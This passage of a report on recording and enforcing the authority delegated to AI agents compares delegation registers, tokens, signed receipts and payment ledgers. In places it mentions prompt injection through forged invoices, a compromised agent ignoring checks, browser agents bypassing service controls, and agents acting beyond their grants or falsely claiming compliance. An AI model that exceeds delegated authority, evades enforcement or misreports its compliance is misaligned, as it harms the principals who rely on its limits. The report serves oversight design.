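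Jones approved the flats on the day that Smith gave him a long report recommending approval. Wyn Williams found that Jones had relied heavily on the report, so that if its recommendation was irrational, his decision was too. The same reasoning could apply if an AI system wrote the report. Section 101 allows a council to delegate to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another authority, so on that wording a council couldn't delegate a planning power to an AI agent. It could delegate the power to an officer who used one, since section 101 also covers acts that help to carry out a function.

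The list would then show a human officer beside every power, even if she approved each of the system's recommendations within a minute. The public record would be correct, but the AI system would be making the decisions in practice. The entry would reveal this only if it stated what the system does and how closely the officer reviews its work, and section 100G requires neither.

### Forty years without the power to delegate

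For about 40 years, the board of the Housing Corporation, a government body that funded and regulated housing associations, passed decisions down to committees and staff although no statute allowed it to. The Corporation had no equivalent of section 101, which let councils delegate. It discovered the problem late in 2005. Public Finance's *New law to clear way for housing body* (2006) reported that decisions taken below board level were open to legal challenge, although nobody had yet brought one. From 12 January 2006 the full board took every decision.

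The housing minister, Yvette Cooper, announced on 14 February that the government would legislate. On 2 May she took what she called a "relatively short Bill" through committee, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Housing Corporation (Delegation) etc. Bill* (2006). The *Housing Corporation (Delegation) etc. Act 2006* became law on 19 July. One sentence allowed the Corporation to delegate any of its functions to its members, committees, sub-committees or employees. Another treated it as having always had that power, which validated four decades of decisions. Less than three years later, on 1 April 2009, an order dissolving the Corporation repealed the sentence granting the power for England and Wales.

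The kind of list that section 100G requires would not have exposed the mistake. Even if the Corporation had listed every delegated power beside the right job title, with accurate limits and dates, an auditor comparing the list with practice would have found that the staff held the right posts and stayed within their limits. To find the fault, she would have had to ask what entitled the board to delegate at all, and nobody had much reason to ask that while the work went smoothly.

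Long practice counted for so much in Leeds because the councillors had a legal power to delegate, and their conduct could show that they had used it. The Corporation's board had no such power, and 40 years of acting as if it did could not create one.

The same fault could easily occur with AI agents. UW-Whitewater forbids staff to sub-delegate their authority to sign contracts. If a manager there let an agent sign them, a ledger might correctly record her name, the date and a $5,000 limit, but the agent would still have no authority. The entry would need to cite the rule that allowed her to pass the power on, and someone would have to check that the rule existed. The Corporation could ask Parliament for a retrospective remedy, but the manager would have to ask the university, which might refuse.

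## Registers and signed records proposed for AI agents

Some of the records proposed for AI agents are forms that people fill in and keep. Others are digitally signed files that software checks before an agent may act. For the small firm's owner, a good form would list everything she has permitted, and a good signed file would let software stop an agent from going beyond its permission. She needs both the list and the check, but most proposals provide one much better than the other.

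### A profile for each deployment

The most detailed of the forms is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum published in May 2026 with the consultancy Capgemini. An organisation writes one profile for each deployment, meaning an agent used in a particular workflow, so software that answers customers in one department and pays invoices in another needs two profiles. Each profile has seven sections, and the last column of the table fills them in with invented details for the small firm's invoice agent.

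| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits of the task, named owner | Pays supplier invoices but doesn't choose suppliers; the firm's owner answers for it |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data, jurisdictions | Accounting software and business bank account, UK |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint for each action that could do serious harm | May pay up to £500 against a matching order; the owner approves other payments; may never change a supplier's bank details |
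| D. Controls and enforcement | Technical means of holding the agent to section C | The agent's bank login refuses payments above £500 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests before release, and evidence required before the agent gets more authority | Handled 200 past invoices correctly; needs six months without a wrong payment before the limit rises |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Activity, failures and dated changes | Paid one invoice twice on 9 July; owner switched on duplicate check on 10 July |
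| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates, events that reopen the decision | Owner signed on 1 March; reviews every six months and after any change of software |

Section D deals with the gap between authority and technical permission. The World Economic Forum wants a technical control to enforce every limit in section C. It treats section D as complete only when the controls work in the live system, nobody can bypass them in normal operation, and the organisation has tested how to pause the agent and withdraw its access. An invoice agent with a written limit of £500 and a bank login that allows payments of up to £10,000 would fail that test. A critical limit also may not depend solely on another AI system monitoring the agent.

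A cap on total spending is optional. The playbook suggests spending caps and rate limits mainly because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large bills for computing and paid tools. The firm's owner could complete all seven sections and enforce the £500 limit, and still have no limit on the total that the agent pays out.

When several agents work together, the organisation treats them as one deployment with a single profile. If one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. For example, if a travel agent with a £200 limit asks a payment agent with a £500 limit to buy a ticket, the payment agent can spend no more than £200 on that request. This works inside one organisation. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent may have conflicting approval rules, but offers no general way to resolve the conflict.

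Under the profile, an organisation that retires an agent should also record that it has withdrawn the agent's authority and who has taken over the tasks. Many tables of human authority record this poorly, as the roads agency in New South Wales found after its reorganisations.

Organisations may choose how much detail each of the seven sections needs according to risk, since completing them all in full would be a lot of work for a modest agent. They may also leave out small experiments that employees build for themselves, until the agent connects to company systems, works across teams or does something consequential. This rule is sensible, but it relies on somebody noticing the change, and nobody did at Holmström's billing desk.

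The World Economic Forum drew on workshops, interviews and meetings of its working group for the profile, which it calls an early contribution that will need revision. It expects the profile to speed up deployment and lower risk, but gives no results from organisations that have used one.

### Smaller units: the action, the capability and the decision

One autonomy level for a whole workflow can hide important differences between actions. The owner might let the firm's refund agent look up orders and correct their status on its own, because she can reverse a wrong status in seconds. She might want to approve every email to a customer, because nobody can unsend one. She might let the agent refund up to £50 without asking and handle larger refunds herself. A register with a separate level for each kind of action would show all of this in one row. It would also make clear that a single command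 that both refunds £30 and emails the customer has to wait for her approval, because the email needs it.

Fabiano's rows are narrower still, with one for each delegated capability. Each row also has columns for the capability's impact, a "double risk", the limit of the authority, the human control, the evidence and the person responsible. Someone could find every agent that can send money by reading down the list, whereas with the World Economic Forum's profiles they would have to check section C of every document.

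The tool counts the agents, the rows that comply with the method and the rows that contain errors. It checks only how the user has filled in the form, so it would catch a missing responsible person but not a £500 limit entered for a login that allows £10,000. None of the seven columns is for a date, so the owner would need to note dates elsewhere to answer an accountant who asks "since when?" The entries stay on the user's device unless she exports them, which protects her privacy but means colleagues see the list only if she sends it to them.

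Coney, founder of the firm WorkWise Solutions, starts with decisions instead of agents. Writing in October 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Coney describes a partner in an investment firm who asks whether anyone checked a figure that a model produced for a committee memo, and a regulator who asks how the firm reached a decision. Coney says such questions come down to whether a named person owned the decision and whether the firm has a record of it. The proposed register would show which AI systems can make decisions, who reviews and approves their output, and how the firm documents the result.

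These enquiries need different records. An investor who wants to know which systems take part in investment decisions can consult a standing register. The partner who doubts a figure in a memo can use the register to find out who should have checked it, and so whom to ask, but he needs the approval record for that memo to find out whether she did.

### Credentials that another company can check

Forms stay with the principal, so an airline or a bank dealing with her agent cannot see them. If the firm's owner asks an agent to book a flight, she could give it her card number and tell it to stay within £300. The limit would then hold only if the agent obeyed her and nobody tricked it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent carry a credential that the booking service can verify. The service would store the card securely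 and enforce the limit itself.

Their design extends two protocols that much of the web already uses. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one application access to data held by another, such as a calendar. OpenID Connect adds a way for a service to confirm who the person is through an identity provider such as Google. Both work by passing tokens, which are small data files that a service can check. The design has three of them:

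- The user's ID token identifies the person. Ordinary logins already use it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its capabilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token, which is new, states that this person has authorised this agent. The person signs it digitally, and it refers to the other two tokens.

The delegation token can also contain the limits of the grant, the agent's goal, and an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the person has withdrawn permission. The owner would log in to her identity provider, register the agent there and sign the token. The agent would show the token to the booking service, which would check the signature and the two identities before letting the agent act.

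South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to limit an agent on their own, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They recommend formal rules about resources, such as which folders an agent may open. In their example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model translates the sentence into formal rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. South and colleagues concede that the user may miss a subtle mistake in the translation and that long rules are harder to check. They leave testing such translations to future work.

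A delegation token is meant mainly for the service that receives it. In one example, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses in an online medical portal. The portal gives the agent the doctor's full access, including to a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording, which the agent cannot process. The doctor overlooks a standard warning that some information went unused. If the token had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. The token still wouldn't have given the doctor a list of the other agents she has authorised or what they may do.

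The design allows separate credentials for work and private life, so an agent can't use a principal's work documents to fill in a personal form. But this could scatter her grants more widely, because she has more credentials to keep track of.

South and colleagues suggest one way to bring the grants together. User-Managed Access, an extension of OAuth, lets a person control resources on many servers from one place. With some adaptation, it could let the owner set her policy once and have it pass automatically to all her agents. This would give her a control panel as well as a list, which is more than any form offers. But the paper gives the idea only a paragraph, and it would work only if the companies behind her agents agreed to take instructions from the same server.

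That agreement may be hard to get. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that current OAuth tools work well within one trust domain, such as a company whose agents use its internal systems. Administrators there can manage consent centrally through single sign-on. The tools may fall short when agents work across several companies, and vendors could make this worse by each building their own identity system. South was also the lead author of the earlier paper, so the two are not independent assessments.

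The white paper also describes a difficulty in deciding how broad a grant should be. Users may face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and may start approving them by reflex. Asking for permission in advance reduces the number of requests, but an advance grant has to be broad enough to cover unforeseen situations, so it gives the agent more access than most individual tasks need. Whether a principal has a short list of broad grants or a long list of narrow ones, the list is not easy to review.

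Some agents never need to show a delegation token. An agent that operates a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, bypasses the controls that services place on software connections. If the owner lets such an agent order stock through her logged-in account, the supplier's website may be unable to tell that she isn't placing the order herself. South considers this a common problem with current agents and wants them to act visibly "on behalf of" a user instead.

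### A signed receipt for each grant

When a provider runs the agent, the owner might tell her accounting provider that she wants supplier invoices paid, and the provider writes the detailed instructions the agent follows. If the provider later changes them, its own logs may be the only evidence of what she agreed to. Nelson designed the delegation receipt to give her evidence that the provider cannot alter.

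The provider first shows the owner its instructions to the agent and the proposed permissions, prohibitions and dates. She reviews them and signs the receipt with a private key, a secret code that only she should hold. Her software then sends the receipt to an append-only log, which takes new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A time-stamping service supplies the date, and the agent may start work only after the log confirms the entry.

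The receipt contains a hash of the provider's instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word produces a different code. Before each action, the agent's software hashes the current instructions and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. If the provider has quietly added "also pay invoices without a matching order", the hashes differ and the software blocks the payment. Each log entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the next one. The system still requires some trust in whoever runs the log.

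Comparing instructions is one of 15 checks. The software first checks whether the owner has withdrawn the receipt, then checks her signature, the dates, the permitted actions and the prohibitions. Some later checks apply only if the receipt includes the relevant optional field. For example, the owner can tie a grant to a particular version of the model, so that an update blocks the agent until she authorises it again. The University at Buffalo's draft policy treats a new holder of a post similarly. Wee's purchasing agent, which stopped consulting the live register of suppliers after an update, might well have failed one of these checks if the update changed its instructions, tools or recorded configuration.

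Another optional check covers the source of an instruction. A forged invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. The owner can list the sources the agent may take instructions from and leave documents off the list. However, the algorithm runs this check only when an action has a label stating its source, so an unlabeled action would pass.

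#### Problems with standing grants

In the receipt, Nelson bans ordinary language from the permissions and describes each one as an operation on a resource, such as reading a calendar. The initial operations are read, write, execute, delete and delegate. Neither the operation nor the resource has a place for a sum of money, so the owner's £500 limit doesn't fit. She could put the limit in an optional field for extra information, but software that doesn't recognise the field must ignore it. Alternatively, the provider could define a resource called something like "payments-under-500", but the owner would have to trust that the name was accurate.

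The draft is also inconsistent about whether an agent can reuse a receipt, as a standing grant requires. In one passage, the software refuses a receipt only if another check on it is still running, but in the detailed algorithm it refuses any receipt that an agent has already presented in the same session. Under the algorithm, the invoice agent would need a new session or a new receipt for each further invoice, which would make a standing grant close to an approval.

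The recommended default prohibitions have a similar fault. They are meant to block writing, deleting and executing except where the receipt allows it, but as worded they block these operations on everything, and the software applies prohibitions even to actions the receipt permits. An agent with explicit permission to update the accounts could therefore never update them. Nelson could correct both faults with a few changes to the text, but anyone who built the software from this version would have to guess what he meant.

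Users might still grant more authority than they realise, which is a larger difficulty. In Nelson's example, a user lets an agent write to her calendar without realising that this might allow it to delete every event. His partial remedy is to run the agent first in a test environment with no access to real data, record everything it tries to use, and draft the permissions from that list. The user then reviews a plain-language summary before signing. This should produce narrower permissions than guesswork, although a trial run may miss a task that comes up only once a year.

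#### Passing a grant to another agent

An agent with a receipt can issue a sub-receipt to another agent. The sub-receipt must allow strictly less than the original, carry over every prohibition and fall within the same dates. An agent therefore cannot hand its whole job to a replacement. Nelson's rule is stricter than the one at OIST in Okinawa, where nobody may pass on more authority than they hold. The recommended maximum is three handovers before a person has to sign again.

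When the owner cancels a receipt, the cancellation can cover every sub-receipt beneath it or only the receipt she named. If it covers only that receipt, the agents further down keep their authority until someone cancels theirs too. This helps if she wants to remove one faulty agent and let the rest carry on. But if she doesn't know the sub-receipts exist, she may think she has withdrawn a grant that is still partly in force.

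#### Enforcement and status

A receipt cannot restrain a compromised agent that requests the check and then ignores the result. Nelson therefore adds two more layers. The agent would run inside protected hardware that detects any change to its software, and the core of the operating system would block actions that the receipt doesn't cover. Nelson considers all three layers necessary to prevent anyone from bypassing the enforcement.

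Nelson lists one implementation, an early prototype from his own company, Authproof. It passes 1,305 tests, but it simulates the hardware protection and so doesn't meet the draft's full requirements. The tests check whether the code behaves as its developers intended, not whether people read a receipt before signing it or whether a provider would accept one.

The draft is an individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. Such drafts last for up to six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as "work in progress". The version of 13 June 2026 expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson proposed the draft for the informational category, so it wouldn't be a standard even if the IETF published it.

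### One authority record for a whole organisation

The company ChainIT offers a record of authority that can include sums of money. *Provable Authority*, a white paper by five of its executives dated 1 September 2026, describes this versioned record, which an organisation's employees and agents share. It sets out who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long, and which decisions need more than one person.

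An agent gets its authority from a person who already has authority under the organisation's record. The grant has its own entry, which names that person and the version of the record in force at the time. It lists the permitted purposes, the parties the agent may deal with, the types of transaction and the payment methods. It also contains limits on each payment and on the total, the dates, the point at which a person must approve, the conditions for withdrawal and a rule on passing the authority on. A separate entry identifies the agent, including its software, its tools and the person responsible.

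The link to a version lets an auditor see which rules applied on the day of a payment. English councils don't have to keep that history in their public lists. In ChainIT's system, nobody edits old records, and each change creates a new record linked to the previous one.

An agent needs a new credential for each payment, in addition to the grant. The system checks that the grant is still valid, then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. The credential contains a hash of the payment details, including the payee, amount and destination account. If a fraudster changes the account number after the check, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. The agent can propose a payment but never has unrestricted access to the account. A person must approve any new payee, higher amount or irreversible payment method, and must confirm their identity biometrically.

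ChainIT's system also guards against simultaneous requests, which can breach any cap on total spending that several agents share. Suppose the owner sets a cap of £5,000 a month and her agents have spent £4,800. Two agents each ask to pay £200 at the same moment. Each request fits within the cap, but together they would take the total to £5,200. The system sets the money aside as soon as it accepts the first request, so it refuses the other one.

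*Provable Authority* describes what amounts to a working design for a ledger of spending authority, but the system can block only payments that go through ChainIT's platform or a compatible partner's. If an invoice agent also has an ordinary bank login, it can pay suppliers without the ledger recording it. The ledger's fields are designed for payments, so it would be an awkward fit for an agent that answers customer email. The paper is a company's account of its own product, based partly on its own patents and platform documents, and it notes that support varies between installations. An independent test of the system would be more useful than further detail about its design.

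### Whether the owner could see every grant

The table compares where a principal could look up several grants at once under each proposal. It leaves out Coney's register, which is mainly for assigning responsibility for decisions.

| Record | Unit of record | What holds the agent to it | Where to see several grants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum profile | One deployment | Controls that the organisation builds | A possible registry of profiles |
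| Fabiano's records | One capability | Nothing in the tool | The tool's own list |
| Delegation token of South and colleagues | One person's delegation to one agent | The service that receives it | A shared policy server, suggested only in outline |
| Nelson's receipt | One signed grant | Checks before every action, with protected hardware | The log |
| Grant record in *Provable Authority* | One grant to one agent | The payment platform | The organisation's authority record |

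Only Fabiano's list could include all five of the owner's agents today. She could enter the invoice limit, the subscriptions, the refunds, the stock orders and the email in one afternoon. But she would have to remember them all, including the permissions that a software update added by default, and forgetting was her original problem. The tool cannot warn her about a grant she never entered.

The World Economic Forum's proposed registry would give an overview of an organisation's deployments. If it were an inventory with a line for each deployment, a manager would still have to open every profile to add up the grants, as with Holmström's contracts. The Forum wants the profiles to become machine-readable over time. Software could then find every agent with permission to make payments, which would bring the registry much closer to a ledger.

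Nelson's log, by contrast, would collect grants as the owner makes them. Each entry includes a hash of the signer's public key, so the owner could search for everything she has signed. Withdrawals go into the same log. A default that arrived in an update would have no receipt, and an agent that followed the protocol would refuse to act on it. But the draft recommends changing keys at least every 90 days, and receipts signed with an old key stay valid until they expire, so after a year she might have to search under four or five keys. If her providers used different logs, she would have to search each one. The software is also built to check a receipt that an agent presents, so she would need another program to list the grants now in force.

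The authority record in *Provable Authority* comes closest to a complete view for a company that pays everybody through one platform, but it covers only spending. A large company that already manages its staff's access through single sign-on could also do better than the small firm. Its administrators can see which internal tools an agent may use, and South expects existing software to manage that well. But they would see only technical permissions, and would still need to know what each manager meant the agent to do.

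The signed records also don't work together. Delegation tokens depend on an identity provider, receipts on a log, and ChainIT's grants on ChainIT's own record of the organisation. If the owner's bank adopted one system and her accounting software another, she would have two partial lists in different formats and nothing from providers that had adopted neither. The World Economic Forum hopes profiles will eventually travel with agents from one company to another, but says this depends on progress in identity standards, cross-platform governance and cross-border compliance rules.

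## What each entry must record

None of the existing proposals would give the small firm's owner a full list of what her agents may do, so suppose she writes one herself. After her accountant's questions in March 2026, she searches her programs and chat histories and finds eight standing grants, three more than she remembered. She can decide what to record about each grant by starting from the questions people will later ask. The accountant wants to know what an agent may spend, and since when. A supplier may ask whether an agent had the right to place an order, and in a year the owner may wonder why she made the grant.

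The table matches each question to a field and fills in the field for her invoice agent. The firm and its figures are invented.

| Question | Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What may it decide? | Matter | Whether to pay a supplier invoice that matches an order |
| Which system is it? | Agent and model | Invoice agent in the accounting software, model A |
| Who allowed this, and by what right? | Grantor and power | The owner, as sole director |
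| How much may it spend? | Limits per act and in total | £500 an invoice, £5,000 a month |
| Does anyone look first? | Autonomy level | Pays without asking, reports on Fridays |
| What must it leave alone? | Exclusions | New suppliers, changes of bank details |
| May it hand the work on? | Sub-delegation | No |
| Since when, and until when? | Start and review dates | 1 March 2025, review on 1 September 2026 |
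| Why did we allow it? | Reason | Small invoices took up the owner's Friday afternoons |
| How do we stop it? | Withdrawal | Turn off payments in the software and cancel the agent's bank login |
| Was it always like this? | Change since the last version | Monthly total added on 2 March 2026 |

In Australia, Queensland's *Local Government Regulation 2012* requires a much shorter list. A council's register of delegations must identify who holds each power, describe the power and cite the legislation behind it. For powers that the council itself delegates, the register must also summarise the resolution, with its date, number and conditions. The chief executive may add other information, but the regulation doesn't require a total, a reason or a review date.

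### Who may decide what

Each entry should state the matter delegated as a decision rather than an activity. The owner's email agent has permission to "answer routine email", and in November it promised a customer a free replacement for a cracked lamp. That wording doesn't rule out the promise, although she never meant to let software give away stock. If the entry read "answer questions about delivery dates and opening hours", she could see at once that the agent had gone too far.

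Each entry must name the agent exactly enough for the owner to find the right settings page. Suppose she has two agents that she calls "the assistant", one in her email program and one in her web shop. When customers start receiving discounts she dislikes, she switches off the email agent by mistake, and the web shop agent keeps giving the discounts. ChainIT keeps a separate identity record for each agent, but a small firm can manage with a precise name and a model version.

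Each entry must record who made the grant and whether they had the authority to make it. The owner's bookkeeper set up the eighth grant, which lets an agent give overdue customers another 30 days to pay. The owner had asked her to chase late payers but had never let her agree new payment dates. If the entry left out the grantor, the owner would probably assume that she had set it up herself and forgotten. If it named the bookkeeper but not what she was authorized to grant, a reader would assume that she had the right. The discount agent came already switched on in a software update, so the accurate entry for its grantor is "nobody, default accepted on 17 November".

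Exclusions need a line of their own, as two Queensland registers show. Blackall-Tambo Regional Council's *Register of Delegations* gives the chief executive the power to dedicate compulsorily acquired land as a road and to sell additional land the council has taken. Gladstone Regional Council's *Register of Delegations* lists both powers with the note "Remain with Council". If Gladstone had left them out, a reader could not tell whether councillors had kept the powers or overlooked them. Similarly, the owner has decided to stop selling candles, but an entry that allows her stock agent to place "stock orders up to £300" appears to include them.

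Each entry must record any sub-delegation. Suppose the stock agent passes price comparisons to another company's agent, which can also place orders. If the entry doesn't mention this, the owner sees one agent with a £300 limit when two can place orders. Cassowary Coast Regional Council's *Register of Delegations*, also from Queensland, publicly lists both the council's delegations and the chief executive's sub-delegations, so a resident can trace a power to the officer who uses it in a single document.

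### Limits per act and limits in total

The next table shows the eight grants as the owner found them, before she recorded any totals. She worked out the last column herself because none of her programs showed it.

| | What the agent may do | Since | Limit per act | Acts in a typical month | Most it could commit in that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay supplier invoices | 1 March 2025 | £500 | 40 | £20,000 |
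| 2 | Renew software subscriptions | 14 April 2025 | £60 | 15 | £900 |
| 3 | Refund customers | 2 June 2025 | £50 | 30 | £1,500 |
| 4 | Reorder stock | 21 July 2025 | £300 | 20 | £6,000 |
| 5 | Answer routine email | 8 September 2025 | None | 400 | No sum |
| 6 | Book couriers | 6 October 2025 | £40 | 50 | £2,000 |
| 7 | Send discount codes | 17 November 2025 | 10% of an order | 60 | Depends on the orders |
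| 8 | Give customers more time to pay | 12 January 2026 | 30 days | 10 | No sum |

The £500 limit on each invoice permits £20,000 a month at 40 invoices. The owner never chose that total, and she hasn't noticed it because her real invoices average £110 and come to about £4,400 a month. A fraudster or a faulty agent could take the difference without breaking a rule. The grant also doesn't limit the number of invoices, so the total would rise to £40,000 with 80 invoices.

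The last column adds up to £30,400, but this counts the £6,000 of stock orders twice, because they come back as supplier invoices that the invoice agent pays. The firm's agents could therefore spend about £24,400 in a typical month, plus whatever the discounts and late payments cost.

Some payment standards already require both kinds of limit. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), a UK standard, covers arrangements in which a customer gives one approval for a series of future payments. For a type called sweeping, the customer's consent must show the payee, the maximum amount per payment, the maximum total per day, week, month or other set period, and an expiry date or the word "ongoing". The bank must reject any payment outside those limits.

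The entry also needs to define the period a spending limit covers. Under a limit of £5,000 per calendar month, an agent could spend £5,000 on 31 March and another £5,000 on 1 April. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, avoids this by checking rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals.

Other designs have fields that are easy to mistake for a total. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol that lets one agent prove what another has delegated to it, a "budget" of 50 means that the agent given a task may spend up to 50 cents on it. The check leaves tracking of past spending to other software. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for agents, describes a possible public registry showing that an agent may commit its company to "obligations up to $10,000". A supplier checking the registry would need to know whether that limit applies to each deal or to all deals together.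 *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, finds that the authorisation rules for these payments also lack a running total.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents working for one company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company limited the unrecoverable money at risk to $250,000 per trading day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Ten agents stayed within the limit, while a thousand reached 48 times the limit. Halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked fairly well if the system detected losses instantly, but with a delay of fifty time steps, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

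A running balance, checked before each order, kept every run within the limit. It also blocked 86% of the buying during the rush, including orders the company might have wanted. The exact multiples depend on the order sizes and price alert that Mohammadi chose, and they don't measure how often real agents all buy at once. The arithmetic is the same as in the owner's table.

Mohammadi would also count the likely unrecoverable loss instead of the price, because a company can cancel a draft order at little cost but not a signed long-term contract. This measure is more accurate, but someone has to estimate the loss for each kind of act. The owner is probably better off with totals in pounds, which she can check against a bank statement.

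A limit on a total must also hold when an agent delegates part of its authority. If the stock agent has £1,000 left this month and passes £400 of that to a helper, it should have £600 left itself. Otherwise the two could spend £1,400. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming tool for agents that splits budgets in this way. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by passing a helper a negative budget. The developers fixed this in the next version. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also applies the principle to limits on the number of handovers, irreversible acts and the sensitivity of data, which can only tighten as work passes down a chain.

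### Autonomy, dates, reasons and withdrawal

An entry that records a spending limit but not the agent's autonomy level can mislead. In August the owner approved each stock order, and since October the agent has placed orders alone, but the limit has stayed at £300. An accountant who watched her approve orders in August might still tell the firm's insurer that a person checks every order.

One-off approvals can also make the limit unclear. In February the agent referred a £900 invoice to the owner, and she approved it. A colleague who saw the payment in the action log but had no ledger might conclude that the agent may pay £900 invoices without asking.

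Each entry must record a start date, so that the owner can check whether an earlier act was authorised. If the agent renewed a subscription on 2 April 2025 and the grant began on 14 April, the owner can question the renewal. Without the start date, that renewal would look the same as the authorised ones. Each entry also needs a review date, which prompts the owner to reconsider authority given for a temporary reason. Without one, an agent allowed to book couriers because of the Christmas rush might still be booking them in March.

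Each entry must record why the principal granted the authority. Suppose a principal allowed refunds of up to £50 during a courier strike in June, when many parcels arrived late, and the strike ended in July. Without a recorded reason, the bookkeeper can't tell whether the £50 limit still has a purpose, and will probably leave it in place in case it does.

Each entry should list every place where the principal must act to withdraw the grant, since there may be more than one. For example, she might switch off subscription renewals in the program where she first allowed them, but if the agent has saved her card details with six software companies, the renewals will continue. Withdrawal is simpler for Open Banking customers, because once they withdraw consent at their bank, the bank must reject further payments.

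### A grant that grew, changed model and ended

After the accountant's visit, the invoice grant went through four more versions.

| From | Limit per invoice | Limit per month | Model | What changed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | £500 | None | A | New grant |
| 2 March 2026 | £500 | £5,000 | A | Total added after the accountant's questions |
| 20 April 2026 | £1,500 | £12,000 | A | Packaging supplier began sending one large invoice a month |
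| 15 June 2026 | £1,500 | £12,000 | B | Provider replaced the model; owner kept the limits |
| 10 September 2026 | None allowed | None allowed | B | Withdrawn after the agent paid for goods that had not arrived |

Suppose that on 2 April 2026 the agent paid an invoice for £1,240 when its limit was £500. If the owner had overwritten the entry when she raised the limit, anyone checking in May would see a limit of £1,500 and conclude that the payment was in order. A payment of £1,240 on 4 May was within the limit that day, but it would look unauthorised after September if the ledger held only current grants.

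Old versions have to stay visible, each with its dates. They don't determine what an agent may do today, which the system in *Provable Authority* checks separately. The owner can mark the latest version "in force" or "ended". Gladstone Regional Council has published a copy of its register with tracked changes, so readers don't have to compare two long documents line by line.

Expanding an agent's authority needs more care than reducing it. In *AESP*, any change that broadens an agent's permissions requires a person's authorisation. The owner could follow a similar rule by letting her bookkeeper lower a limit at once but allowing only herself to raise one.

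The entry from 15 June is the easiest to leave out because the owner changed nothing. Given the instruction "pay invoices that match an order", Model A paid only when the firm's records showed that the goods had arrived, whereas Model B pays if the supplier and amount are right. Without the model field, the entry would look identical from April to September, and anyone investigating the mistaken payments would have no reason to look at June.

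Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this kind of change in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, giving the same rules and memory to three open-weight models. Whether a replacement changed the agent's decisions significantly depended on the pair of models. Every model's output claimed full compliance with the rules, so asking the new model whether it understood its instructions would have revealed nothing. These results may not predict what a commercial invoice agent would do, but they are a good reason to check an agent's decisions instead of its assurances. The owner could run 200 past invoices through model B and compare its decisions with model A's, although the sample might not include an invoice for missing goods.

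The model is likely to change during any long grant. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, reports that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update them without publishing what changed. Microsoft says a company using its Azure cloud service can choose whether its application moves to a new model version automatically or stops working when the old one retires. A company that chooses automatic upgrades gets an email before a retirement but doesn't have to act on it. A developer of programming agents interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that although the team had changed nothing, a new model version "may cause the whole system to regress or improve".

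Even if an entry names the model correctly, it can miss other changes to the system. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects how it behaves for users. For example, the provider might change a safety filter, or the rule that chooses which model answers a request, without changing the model. Since the owner isn't told about these changes, she can instead record when she last tested the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. A bank might accept that interruption more readily than a firm with one bookkeeper.

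When the owner withdrew the grant on 10 September, the agent had already scheduled three payments for the 12th. She has to decide whether they go ahead, and the ledger should record her decision, since a payment made two days after the grant ended will otherwise look like a breach. She also has to decide what happens to a helper that reads documents for both the invoice agent and the stock agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid. Under that rule, the helper would keep working for the stock agent and lose only the authority it had through the invoice grant.

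### How much one entry should cover

The owner's eight grants might require 240 tool permissions, such as "read invoice", "read order" and "create payment". A ledger that listed every permission would be accurate but almost useless to her. To find out whether an agent may give a customer a discount, she would have to know that the relevant line is the one that lets it write to a particular field in the order database.

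Five broad sentences would have the opposite fault:

- Agents may pay routine bills.
- Agents may keep the shop in stock.
- Agents may look after customers.
- Agents may manage subscriptions.
- Agents may arrange deliveries.

She could read this ledger in ten seconds, but "look after customers" might or might not include discounts, refunds and free lamps.

A workable rule is to write one entry for each kind of decision that the principal would want to be asked about if the agent had no standing permission. The owner wouldn't want to be asked each time the invoice agent opened a file, but she would before it paid a bill, so all the permissions needed for a payment belong in one entry. An entry is too broad if one of its fields needs two different values, because it then covers two decisions. The owner wants the email agent to answer questions about opening hours without asking her, but she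 wants to approve any free replacement. The autonomy field can't hold both, so the email entry becomes two, and her ledger has nine entries.

Blackall-Tambo's register of powers delegated to its chief executive runs to 778 pages, mostly with one row for each power in each statute. Deciding to take someone's land and paying the fee to register it have separate rows. Under the owner's rule, many rows would merge, which would also address CfGS's warning about overdetailed schemes. But a council has readers the owner doesn't, such as a landowner who challenges one step in court and may ask who had the power to take it. A row for each power helps to answer that question.

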